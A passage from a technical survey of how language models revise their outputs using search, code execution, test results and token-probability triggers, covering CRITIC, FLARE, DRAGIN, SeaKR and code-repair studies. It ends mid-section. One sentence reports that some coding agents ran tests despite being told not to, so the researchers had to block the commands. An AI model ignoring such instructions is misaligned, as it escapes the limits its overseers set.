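To find out what the tools contribute, Gou and colleagues also ran CRITIC without them. When answering questions, the model wrote the "evidence" itself instead of searching. For mathematics, it received no information from the interpreter, and for toxicity, it rated its own text. The rest of the procedure stayed the same, so the model still had the extra attempts and the worked examples of criticism.

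The table gives the results for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). AmbigNQ and TriviaQA contain general knowledge questions, SVAMP contains short arithmetic word problems, and TabMWP contains math problems about tables. Every row but the last gives the percentage of correct answers. The last row gives the toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 50% for toxicity.

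| Task | First draft | CRITIC without the tool | CRITIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| HotpotQA | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| SVAMP | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| TabMWP | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Toxicity probability | 0.192 | 0.223 | 0.040 |

In question answering, most of CRITIC's gain came from search. On HotpotQA, it gained 7.6 points with search and only 0.4 without it. Search accounted for about two thirds of the 10.2-point gain on AmbigNQ. Even with search, the gain on TriviaQA was small, at 11 questions out of 500.

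In mathematics, by contrast, most of the improvement came without the tool. ChatGPT gained 4.5 points on GSM8K without feedback from the interpreter and another 1.2 points with it, or about 16 of 1,319 problems. On TabMWP, 12 of the 14 points gained came without the tool. Most wrong programs run without crashing, and the interpreter does not check whether the number they produce answers the question. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists other reasons why a second attempt may score higher, including the chance to sample again, corrections to the answer's format and the additional computation.

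The older text-davinci-003 needed the interpreter more. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.1% to 68.3% when it revised without the tool and rose to 72.2% with it (71.2% in another table in the paper). On SVAMP, its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 80.7% both with and without the interpreter. Most first drafts on SVAMP were already right, so revision could make more answers wrong than it could correct. Among the LLaMA-2 models, the gain on TabMWP increased with size, from 4.7 points at 7 billion parameters to 16 at 70 billion.

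The order of drafting and searching also mattered. Gou and colleagues gave a ReAct agent the same search tool, but it searched before answering. With ChatGPT, it scored 63.7% on TriviaQA, about nine points lower than the drafts written from memory. CRITIC, which searched after drafting, scored 75.1%. The model already knew many of the answers, and a short extract from one web page was apparently more useful for checking that knowledge than for replacing it.

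### Toxicity and its grader

The fall in toxicity probability from 0.192 to 0.040 is the largest improvement in the table, and without the outside score the text became slightly more toxic. But Perspective API both supplied the feedback and graded the final text. The model revised each continuation until it scored below 10% or the model ran out of corrections, and the grading counted a continuation as toxic only above 50% on the same scale, so the low final figure is partly a result of the design. It shows that the model can lower a Perspective score on request, but readers might still find some of the text offensive, and Gou and colleagues report no human ratings of toxicity.

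The revised text was almost as fluent and as varied as the original. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the wording was to another model, rose only from 14.5 to 15.7. The scores were also close to those of earlier methods that required training, such as Quark, which had a toxicity probability of 0.035. Those methods used GPT-2, a much older model, so the comparison is loose. Quark also used Perspective scores as its training reward, so it has the same problem with its grader.

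Perspective API will close after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so repeating the experiment after that will require a different tool.

### Critiques against fresh samples

As with Reflexion's lessons, the gain from a critique may come only from the extra try. Gou and colleagues tested this on the question datasets by comparing CRITIC with best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model answered each question *n* times from scratch and the system kept the answer that scored highest against the reference. CRITIC also used oracle feedback, because it revised only wrong answers, so the two methods are reasonably comparable.

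CRITIC's average exact match score across the three datasets was 4.5 points higher with text-davinci-003 and 3.3 points higher with ChatGPT. Gou and colleagues concluded that critiques provide evidence and suggestions that fresh samples lack.

The averages include some losses for CRITIC. With ChatGPT, best-of-*n* won on TriviaQA, 82.0% to 80.9%. Best-of-*n* also won five of the nine comparisons with LLaMA-2 models: all three on HotpotQA and two on TriviaQA, where its lead was as large as 15.5 points. CRITIC won all three on AmbigNQ. A critique therefore helped more than fresh samples for the stronger models of the time, but not reliably for the open-weight ones.

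### Later methods that check claims by searching

CRITIC was one of several methods of its period that corrected finished drafts with outside feedback. Pan and colleagues group it with RARR and FacTool, which check text, and with Self-Debug and Self-Edit, which repair programs after running them. RARR, which appeared in 2022, looks for evidence on each claim in a draft and makes the smallest change that removes an unsupported statement, whereas CRITIC has the model rewrite the whole answer.

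*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that the value of a revision depends on what new information the second pass has. Recent experiments mostly support this. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), web search results helped models detect, locate and correct false statements, generally more than explicit reasoning did. Incomplete or badly matched results reduced the benefit, and weaker models had trouble using even good evidence.

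The first search seems to matter much more than the later ones. *Verify as You Go* (2026) describes a browser extension that uses GPT-4 and web searches to detect fake news. Its accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the search results. Removing only the ability to search again had a smaller effect, and three additional rounds worked best on both datasets.

A more elaborate way of searching again may bring no measurable improvement. *L-MARS* (2025) tested a system that checks the citations in legal answers and, when one fails, chooses a new search to suit the type of failure, such as restricting the dates if a source is out of date. The full system had an F1 score of 0.287, compared with 0.286 for a version that always repeated the search with the text of the claim. Neither the choice of search nor the whole checking step significantly improved on a simpler system that searched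 over several turns.

A model given evidence may reach a correct verdict without relying on it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) tested this by removing the supporting evidence from the input and checking whether the model still gave the same verdict. Models with ordinary fine-tuning judged claims fairly accurately but relied heavily on what they already knew. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, one measure of dependence on evidence was 10.75 for such a model and 99.06 for one trained on examples with the evidence removed. These models were specially trained, so the result may not carry over to models that are only prompted. But it is a reason to test a version without the tool, as Gou and colleagues did, before crediting a search with a correct answer.

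The stopping rule can also give a false impression of success. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a system checked answers about heart disease against official guidelines and rewrote any claim that its verifier rejected. In the four versions tested, at least 96% of the final answers contained no rejected claims. But an audit of 160 flagged claims found that the system had corrected only 38 of the 59 that were really false. It had also rewritten 15 correct claims into errors because the verifier had wrongly rejected them. In other cases, the model made a claim vaguer until the verifier no longer rejected it, which produced an answer that was safer than a false one but less informative.

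A wider search would not prevent all of these failures. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) points out two weaknesses that CRITIC shares: a model that checks its own text may repeat its original reasoning error, and a system with a single search source takes on that source's gaps and biases.

### Later code repair: the error message or the extra attempt

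Code should suit tool feedback well, since running a program takes little compute and a failed test is hard to dispute. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemini families with a simple loop. If a program failed, the model received its old program and the error message and tried again, up to four times. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 points on MBPP.

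These gains are measured against a single attempt, so they include the benefit of trying again. For four of the models, Arimbur also drew five independent samples per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of them passed. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with independent samples (79.9%) than with repair (76.8%). Repair did better for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% versus 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% versus 86.0%). Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% both ways. The largest of these gaps is about six problems. Besides feedback, the two methods differed in decoding, which was greedy for repair and random for the independent samples.

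Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, removed that second difference by making every retry random. The experiment used MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests, and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open-weight model for programming. After a failed first attempt, the model had up to eight retries under one of four conditions:

- a fresh attempt from the original prompt
- the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect
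- the failed program and the test output, with the input, the expected value and the value obtained
- the same test output, with an instruction to explain the failure before rewriting

The second condition is a control that has the form of feedback but provides no details about the error. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model size | First attempt | Fresh attempts | Notice only | Test output | Test output and explanation |
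|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Test output appears to help the smallest model by 12.2 points when compared with the first attempt alone, but the model scores 6.1 points lower with test output than with fresh attempts. Test output did not do significantly better than the bare notice at any model size. At 7 billion parameters, the differences between fresh attempts and the other conditions were no longer significant.

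Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. When models were given their failed program, 33–68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% when they started fresh. The loss was larger for models that did worse on the first attempt, including two from another family, DeepSeek-Coder. This would make sense if the harm from keeping a first attempt depends on how bad that attempt was. It also fits Arimbur's result that repair becomes competitive as models improve, and the finding by Cheng and colleagues that recent, much stronger models did better with their old code and a diagnosis than with a fresh start.

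İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, did find some value in the content of test feedback. The study took 290 cases in which eight samples from a very small model had all failed, and gave the model four more attempts under each condition. Fresh attempts solved 26 cases. Showing the model its failed program solved only 8, and adding generic advice in the same layout as real feedback raised this to 11. Showing it the failed program with the facts from running it solved 26, so the facts offset the harm of seeing the failed program but gave no advantage over fresh attempts. In a small separate sample, generic advice did better than the real facts, so the benefit of the facts is uncertain.

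*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), a study of programs that control robots, also questions whether feedback has to identify the right fault. Feedback written for a different type of failure worked about as well as feedback that matched the failure. The mismatched feedback did 0.8 percentage points better, with a confidence interval from 4.8 points worse to 6.3 points better. In an earlier comparison on 252 failures, the recovery rate was 45 percentage points lower for repair through reflection than for fresh attempts. The reason is unclear because the repair condition both changed the instructions and showed the old code.

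Asking for an explanation before the correction may help stronger models more. In Arimbur's tests, two rounds of repair improved Llama 3.3 70B's score by 6.7 points, or by 12.2 points when the model was prompted to reason step by step about the error. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same prompt increased the gain only from 9.8 to 11.6 points. The 70B model's scores on its first attempts varied by three points between these runs, so part of its 5.5-point difference may be noise.

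The models that started afresh also relied on the tests, because a passing test identified a successful program and ended the retries. These experiments therefore compare the error message with a fresh attempt, and they don't show that running the code is useless. Arimbur and Verma used the benchmark's own tests to recognise success, which Shinn and colleagues had avoided doing.

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 real bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of reported problems in public software projects. In one condition, the agents could run code freely. In another, the researchers told them not to run tests and did not install the software the projects depend on. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed in each half of the sample, which came from different versions of the benchmark.

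| Agent and model | Bugs | No test runs | Free to run tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73 | 75 |

The average difference was 1.25 points. Some agents tried to run tests despite being told not to, so Lin and colleagues repeated one comparison with the test commands blocked. Claude Code then fixed 63% of the bugs instead of 67%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with 100 bugs in each row, a real benefit of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

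Part of the explanation is that these models, since replaced by stronger ones, often did not need feedback. They finished 54–66% of cases with a single edit, whether or not they could run code. When they did need feedback, they often ran the wrong tests. In 81–100% of failed cases, the repair passed the agent's own checks but failed the official tests, so the agent had no sign that it should revise.

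## FLARE: retrieving evidence before an uncertain sentence is kept

CRITIC checks an answer only after the model has finished it. By then, a long answer may contain several sentences built on an early mistake, because a model continues from its own text. FLARE checks each sentence before the model writes the next, and searches for evidence if the model seems unsure of it.

A single search at the start works well for a short factual question, which usually contains the terms to search for. It works less well when one fact is needed to find another, as in the question about why the founder of Versus died. The first search may find that Gianni Versace founded Versus, but the cause of death is more likely to be in an article about Versace, and the system cannot search for his name until it has learned who the founder was.

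Earlier systems searched at fixed intervals, some every 4 to 32 tokens and others after every sentence, using the text the model had just written as the query. Jiang and colleagues, who developed FLARE, objected that the previous sentence may be about something different from the next one, and that a fixed schedule triggers unnecessary searches. Another approach, question decomposition, has the model write sub-questions and search for each, but someone must write worked examples for every new type of task.

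### The direct method

FLARE has two variants. In the main one, direct FLARE, the model's next sentence determines whether to search and what to search for. Let *x* be the user's input, *y₍<ₜ₎* the text accepted before step *t*, and *θ* a threshold between 0 and 1.

1. The system searches with the user's input as the query, and the model uses the results to write the first sentence.
2. For each later sentence, the model writes a temporary version, *ŝₜ* = LM([*x*, *y₍<ₜ₎*]), without any documents. It generates 64 tokens, and the program keeps only the first sentence of these.
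3. The program checks the probability of every token in *ŝₜ*. If none is below *θ*, it accepts the sentence.
4. Otherwise, it forms a query *qₜ* from the sentence and retrieves a set of documents, *D*(*qₜ*).
5. The model writes the sentence again with these documents at the start of the prompt, and the program accepts the new version.
6. The program discards the documents and returns to step 2, until the answer is complete.

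Steps 3 to 5 amount to this rule:

*yₜ* = *ŝₜ*, if every token in *ŝₜ* has a probability of at least *θ*

*yₜ* = LM([*D*(*qₜ*), *x*, *y₍<ₜ₎*]), otherwise

With the threshold *θ* set to 0, FLARE never searches, and with *θ* set to 1, it searches for every sentence. Jiang and colleagues tuned the threshold on separate development questions, choosing 0.8 for most datasets and 0.4 for one. They assumed that a low probability often means the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

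Under this rule, one doubtful name is enough to trigger a search, and longer sentences are more likely to trigger one. If each token independently had a 95% chance of reaching the threshold, a 20-token sentence would avoid a search only 36% of the time.

The program does not check the rewritten sentence again, so it accepts the sentence even if the search found nothing useful and the model is still uncertain.

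### Forming the query

The temporary sentence makes a useful query because it contains the topic the model is about to write about. But it may also contain the mistake the search is supposed to correct, and then the search can retrieve the wrong documents. FLARE has two ways of dealing with this, both using a second threshold, *β*.

The first is masking. The program removes every token with a probability below *β* and searches with the rest of the sentence.

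The second is to write a question. The program picks out each span with probabilities below *β*, and GPT-3.5 Turbo writes a question that the span would answer. For example, if the model is unsure about "the University of Pennsylvania", the question might be "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" If several spans are uncertain, the program searches with a question for each and merges the results into one ranked list.

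### An example: Joe Biden's university

Suppose a model is writing a summary about Joe Biden, and its temporary next sentence is "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania". Jiang and colleagues use this sentence as an example of a mistake, since Biden attended the University of Delaware. The probabilities in the table are invented. The thresholds are *θ* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.4, and every token except "Pennsylvania" has a probability above 0.8.

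| Probability of "Pennsylvania" | Search? | Query after masking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Yes | Joe Biden attended the University of | The model rewrites the sentence with evidence that may name Delaware |
| 0.6 | Yes | Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania | The model rewrites the sentence, but the mistake in the query may have brought up misleading documents |
| 0.9 | No | None | FLARE keeps the false sentence |

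In the last case, FLARE cannot correct the mistake later because it never revises a sentence it has accepted. The false sentence becomes part of the prompt for the rest of the text, so the model may go on to describe Biden's student years in Philadelphia. A later search may well find an article that mentions Delaware, but the model can use that article only for the sentence it is writing then.

FLARE can also search when a sentence is already correct. Suppose the model correctly writes "Delaware" with a probability of 0.95, but "attended" has a probability of only 0.5 because "studied at" was almost as likely. Because 0.5 is below *θ*, the system searches and the model rewrites the sentence. Usually this only wastes a search, but irrelevant documents can also make the new sentence worse.

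### Letting the model request a search

In the other variant, the model requests a search by writing a command in the middle of its answer, such as "[Search(Ghana flag red meaning)]". The idea comes from Toolformer, an earlier method that trains a model to write tool commands. Jiang and colleagues could not train GPT-3.5, so they explained the command in a prompt containing worked examples of searching and of the task, and an instruction to combine the two skills. When the model writes a command, the program runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and deletes the command from the answer.

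The model tended to write too few search commands, but writing too many disrupted the answer. Jiang and colleagues therefore raised the model's raw score for the opening bracket by 2.0, which multiplies its odds by about 7.4, and blocked the bracket for the next few tokens after each search. Even with these changes, this variant scored 42.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 51.0% for direct FLARE. The researchers considered its queries unreliable and concluded that general instructions are a difficult way to teach a model to search.

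### The original results

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with text-davinci-003 on four datasets. Besides 2WikiMultihopQA, they used:

- StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions that need some background knowledge, such as "Would a pear sink in water?"
- ASQA, which has ambiguous questions. An answer to "Where do the Philadelphia Eagles play their home games?" should cover the city, the sports complex and the stadium. In a second version of the test, a hint tells the model what is ambiguous.
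- WikiAsp, which asks for a summary of a topic under given headings.

For WikiAsp, the system searched the web with Bing, excluding Wikipedia and its copies. For the other datasets, it searched Wikipedia with BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The table gives exact match scores, except for WikiAsp, which is scored with UniEval, an automatic measure of factual consistency. All the methods used the same model and search tools.

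| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA | ASQA | ASQA with hint | WikiAsp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 28.2 | 72.9 | 33.8 | 40.1 | 47.1 |
| One search at the start | 39.4 | 68.6 | 40.0 | 43.2 | 52.4 |
| Search every 16 tokens | 43.2 | 71.2 | 39.9 | 43.7 | 51.8 |
| Search every sentence, using the previous one | 39.0 | 71.0 | 39.9 | 44.7 | 52.6 |
| Question decomposition | 47.8 | – | – | – | – |
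| Direct FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 | 41.3 | 46.2 | 53.4 |

FLARE had the highest score in every column, but its lead varied. On 2WikiMultihopQA it answered 58 more of the 500 questions correctly than a single search did. Its lead over question decomposition was only 16 questions, which could be due to chance. However, question decomposition relied on examples that people had annotated for this task, which FLARE did not need.

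On StrategyQA, a single search made the model less accurate. Of only 229 questions, it answered about 167 correctly without retrieval, 157 with one search and 177 with FLARE. Retrieved text can evidently distract a model from something it already knows, so searching less often may help. But FLARE's lead of ten questions over no retrieval is weak evidence that its searches improved the answers.

On ASQA and WikiAsp, one search already provided most of the benefit, and FLARE added only 1.3 and 1.0 points, respectively. The gain on ASQA rose to 3 points when the model received the hint. Jiang and colleagues pointed out that open-ended answers are harder to write and to evaluate.

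FLARE brought no significant gains on two other datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia and ELI5. Replies in Wizard of Wikipedia's conversations are only about 20 tokens long, so there is little need for several searches. ELI5 asks for detailed explanations in response to open-ended questions. A single search did not help significantly there either, possibly because such answers are hard to base on retrieved documents and hard to score.

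### Which parts of FLARE helped

Searching with the next sentence made the biggest difference. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues had the system run a search for every sentence and changed only the query. Using the temporary next sentence instead of the previous one raised the score from 39.0% to 48.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 42.5% to 45.9% on ASQA with hints. Longer queries from earlier text did not help. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the score was about 43% with the last 16 or 32 tokens as the query and 39.0% with all the previous text.

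Masking had a smaller effect. FLARE scored 48.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA without it and 51.0% with the best masking threshold, 0.4, which meant 11 more correct answers. A threshold of 0.6 gave 50.6%. Masking worked about as well as writing questions. On ASQA with hints, masking scored 45.7% and written questions scored 46.2%, and the two had the same UniEval score on WikiAsp.

Jiang and colleagues tested the timing of searches by varying *θ* and recording the share of sentences that triggered a search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the score stopped improving once this share exceeded 60%. On StrategyQA, the score fell when the share exceeded 50%, which again suggests that unnecessary documents can interfere with a correct answer. A share between 40% and 80% usually worked well. The best threshold therefore depends on the task, and a developer needs questions with known answers to find it.

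### DRAGIN: weighting uncertainty by importance

A low probability does not always matter. The model may be unsure about a word like "the", or about a detail that does not affect the rest of the answer. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, changed the trigger to take this into account. For each token *tᵢ*, their method calculates

*S*(*tᵢ*) = *Hᵢ* × *aᵢ* × *sᵢ*

and searches if the result exceeds a threshold. The three factors are:

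- *Hᵢ*, the entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens: *Hᵢ* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), where the sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 if two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, but only 0.06 if one has 0.99 and another 0.01.
- *aᵢ*, the largest attention weight between *tᵢ* and any later token. Attention weights determine how strongly each earlier token influences the model's processing of a later one.
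- *sᵢ*, which is 0 for very common words such as "the" and 1 for all others.

DRAGIN also forms its query differently, using the earlier tokens with the highest attention weights at the point where the model was uncertain, in their original order. The query can therefore include a name from several sentences earlier, which FLARE's query would leave out unless the next sentence repeated it. The program then cuts the text at the uncertain token, and the model continues from there with three new passages in its prompt, whereas FLARE would rewrite the whole sentence.

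Su and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 2 and Vicuna, small open-weight models from 2023. The table gives exact match scores in per cent.

| Dataset | Model | No retrieval | One search | Search every sentence | FLARE | DRAGIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 16.9 | 18.9 | 14.3 | 22.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Llama 2 13B | 18.7 | 24.5 | 27.0 | 22.4 | 30.4 |
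| 2WikiMultihopQA | Vicuna 13B | 14.6 | 17.0 | 18.8 | 15.7 | 25.2 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 2 7B | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.4 | 14.9 | 23.2 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 2 13B | 22.3 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 18.0 | 31.4 |
| HotpotQA | Vicuna 13B | 22.8 | 25.4 | 18.5 | 9.2 | 28.8 |

These results are very different from the original ones. With two more datasets, StrategyQA and a reading comprehension test called IIRC, the comparison covered 12 combinations of model and dataset. FLARE scored lower than searching once in 11 of them, and lower than not retrieving at all in nine. DRAGIN had the best score in ten.

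The problem was mainly when FLARE searched. When Su and colleagues gave every method the same type of query on IIRC, FLARE's trigger gave the lowest scores. With Llama 2 13B, it scored 12.8%, against 17.1% for searching at every sentence and 18.7% for DRAGIN's trigger. When they gave every method DRAGIN's timing on HotpotQA, FLARE's masked sentence was the second-best query. With the same model, it scored 26.2%, ahead of the previous sentence (25.5%) and the full text (25.2%) but well behind DRAGIN's query (31.4%).

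This does not prove that FLARE's trigger fails in general, because the models were much weaker than text-davinci-003 and Su and colleagues wrote their own version of FLARE. A threshold that works for one model may also be wrong for another whose probabilities are higher or lower overall. DRAGIN was less sensitive to its threshold. Its score on HotpotQA stayed between 29.3% and 30.4% as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 1.

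### SeaKR: comparing the model's internal states

FLARE can search needlessly when the model is only choosing between two phrasings, as in the "attended" example. *SEAKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by measuring uncertainty from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally while processing text.

Before each step of reasoning, the model generates 20 versions of the step. The system takes the hidden state at the end of each version, from the middle layer of the model, and measures how much the 20 states differ using the determinant of their Gram matrix, a table of the similarities between all pairs. For two states of length 1 at an angle *φ*, the determinant is 1 − cos² *φ*, which is 0 if the states point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A high determinant means that the versions differ widely, and the system then searches.

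The system builds its query much as FLARE does. The model writes a trial version of the step, and the program removes the low-probability tokens. The search returns three passages. The system tries each one in the prompt and keeps the one that most reduces the model's uncertainty. At the end, the model answers the question twice, once from its reasoning steps and once from all the passages it has collected, and the system chooses the answer with the lower uncertainty.

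With Llama 2 7B, SeaKR scored 30.2% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 22.4% for DRAGIN and 14.3% for FLARE. On HotpotQA, the scores were 27.9%, 23.7% and 14.9%. Yao and colleagues attribute more of the improvement to how SeaKR selects passages and answers than to how it decides when to search. FLARE takes whatever the search engine ranks highest, so even a good, well-timed search can give the model a useless passage.

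FLARE's scores here are identical to those in the DRAGIN study on all three datasets that the studies share. They probably come from the same runs or the same code, so they don't independently confirm FLARE's poor results in that study. FLARE did much better on simpler questions that need only one fact. It scored 25.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real questions from Google users, compared with 13.4% without retrieval and 23.2% for DRAGIN. SeaKR was barely ahead at 25.6%.

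### Newer tests and triggers

FLARE also did much better in a test with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang and Pei, 2026). Every method used the same search system. The table shows exact match scores in per cent. "Ordinary retrieval" searches more often than FLARE and makes the model wait for each result.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
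|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 32.8 | 26.2 | 38.7 | 41.2 |
| FLARE | 65.9 | 63.8 | 70.2 | 68.1 |
| DRAGIN | 67.3 | 65.7 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 69.2 | 65.4 | 73.4 | 71.8 |

Here FLARE was far better than no retrieval and only 1.6 to 3.7 points below ordinary retrieval. It was also faster, averaging 6.8 seconds per answer instead of 9.2. This study used a different model, search method and implementation of FLARE from the DRAGIN study, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results. In both studies, though, DRAGIN did better than FLARE on the two multi-step datasets, and FLARE did not beat the simpler method of searching more often.

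Zhang and Pei also addressed the waiting time. Their system predicts, from the model's internal states, whether the model will become uncertain within the next ten tokens, and starts the search while the model is still writing. This reduced the average time to 5.2 seconds, and the system scored 68.7% on HotpotQA. Unlike FLARE, it requires some training, but only of small added components, not the language model.

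Uncertainty alone may not be enough to decide when a model should search. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, point to questions such as "Who is the CEO of Google?", where the answer changes over time and a model may be confident in an outdated one. A request to write a rap about staying positive needs no facts, but a model may still be uncertain because many different words could come next. Cheng, Li and colleagues tested whether systems search when they should, using a set of instructions of which half required a search. FLARE's trigger was right 56.5% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 57.2% with a 13-billion-parameter one, where guessing would score 50%. The test applied the trigger to whole instructions, whereas FLARE normally decides for each sentence.

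Other recent methods keep the idea of an untrained trigger but look for a better signal:

- *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025) uses changes in entropy from token to token. Its trigger is the second difference, (*Hᵢ* − *Hᵢ₋₁*) − (*Hᵢ₋₁* − *Hᵢ₋₂*), which is large when uncertainty starts to rise quickly. The method smooths these values so that a single unusual token has less effect.
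- *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) still uses token probabilities to decide whether to search, but it searches in two ways, one of which relies on a passage that the model generates. This takes extra time, and the quality of the uncertainty estimates may vary with the model and the way it selects tokens.
- *QuCo-RAG* (2025) estimates uncertainty from the text the model was trained on. The reason it gives is that signals from inside a model, including those used by FLARE, DRAGIN and SeaKR, may not reliably indicate whether a statement is correct.

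The last approach could in principle catch the false sentence about Biden, even at a probability of 0.9. Raising FLARE's threshold enough to catch it would also trigger searches for a great many true sentences.

### Access to token probabilities

Direct FLARE needs token probabilities. DRAGIN also uses attention weights, and SeaKR uses hidden states. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of these, but some providers of closed models have become more restrictive about access.

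OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log probabilities, the usual form in which these services return token probabilities. For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log probabilities from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow this setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Direct FLARE is therefore possible only with some of these models, and only if they answer without reasoning first.

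Google introduced log probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud service, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users have since reported on Google's developer forum that newer models do not return them. According to an error message one user posted in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support the feature. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, got no log probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash but still received them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. But someone in the first thread wrote that the feature had stopped working for Gemini 2.5 too.

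If a model returns only text, a developer can still use FLARE's other variant, in which the model writes its own search commands, but can't adjust the score of the opening bracket that starts a search command. That variant did worse in 2023 partly because the model learned to search only from a prompt. Developers now train models to use search tools.

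## Which errors each feedback signal detects and misses

FLARE can correct a false sentence only if the model assigned a low probability to at least one of the sentence's tokens. Reflexion and CRITIC likewise depend on a failed test, an error message or a search result. Any of these signals can miss an error or reject a correct output, and they differ in the kinds of error they can detect.

### False passes and false failures in self-written tests

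In programming tasks, Reflexion submits a program as soon as it passes the unit tests the model wrote for it. A wrong program can pass these tests (a false pass), usually because none of them covers the case it gets wrong. A correct program can also fail (a false failure) because a test expects the wrong output.

The table shows how often Shinn and colleagues found false passes and false failures with GPT-4. False passes are given as a percentage of the programs that passed the model's tests, and false failures as a percentage of those that failed them.

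| Benchmark | Passed, but wrong | Failed, but right | Score with one answer | Score with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 1.4 | 40 | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 16.3 | 59 | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 13 | 37 | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| MBPP, Rust | 16 | 51 | 70.9 | 75.4 |

The difference in false passes is Shinn and colleagues' explanation for why Reflexion helped on HumanEval in Python but not on MBPP.

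Even if every MBPP program in Python eventually passed the model's tests, 16.3% of those passes would be false, so Reflexion would score 83.7%, hardly more than a single answer does. On HumanEval, it would score 98.6% under the same assumption. False passes were also common in Rust, but Reflexion still improved the scores there, probably because GPT-4's first programs were worse and left more to correct.

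Shinn and colleagues consider a false pass more harmful than a false failure. When an incorrect program passes its tests, the system submits it and the loop ends, so no later step can find the error. When a correct program fails a test, the model can still notice that the test is wrong and leave the program unchanged.

False failures were very common on MBPP in Python, where a failed test was more likely to mean a bad test than a bad program. This may be why Reflexion scored lower there than a single answer. When the first program is wrong but passes its tests, Reflexion submits the same program the model would have submitted without it. These false passes explain why Reflexion had so little to gain on MBPP, but not the whole loss. To score lower than a single answer, Reflexion must have turned some right programs into wrong ones or started with worse programs by chance.

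Some programs are hard to test this way. Shinn and colleagues mention functions with random output, functions that call outside services, and programs that run several tasks at once. A test that expects one exact output may reject a correct program of this kind.

### Token probabilities compared with search

Gou and colleagues compared several ways of detecting wrong answers. ChatGPT answered 500 questions from each of CRITIC's three question datasets, and each method gave every answer a confidence score. The researchers counted an answer as right if its F1 score was above 0.6, a test they found closer to human judgement than exact match.

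Three of the methods used only token probabilities: the probability of the whole answer, the average for its tokens, and the lowest for any token. The last is the kind of signal that FLARE uses. The other methods were:

- Agreement: the model answers the question 20 more times with random sampling, and the score is the share of these answers that match the original one.
- Self-evaluation: the model judges whether its answer is true, without outside information, and the score is the probability it gives to "True".
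- CRITIC: the model searches, writes a critique and then chooses one of four verdicts, from "absolutely correct" (A) to "absolutely wrong" (D).

CRITIC's score combines the probabilities of the four verdicts:

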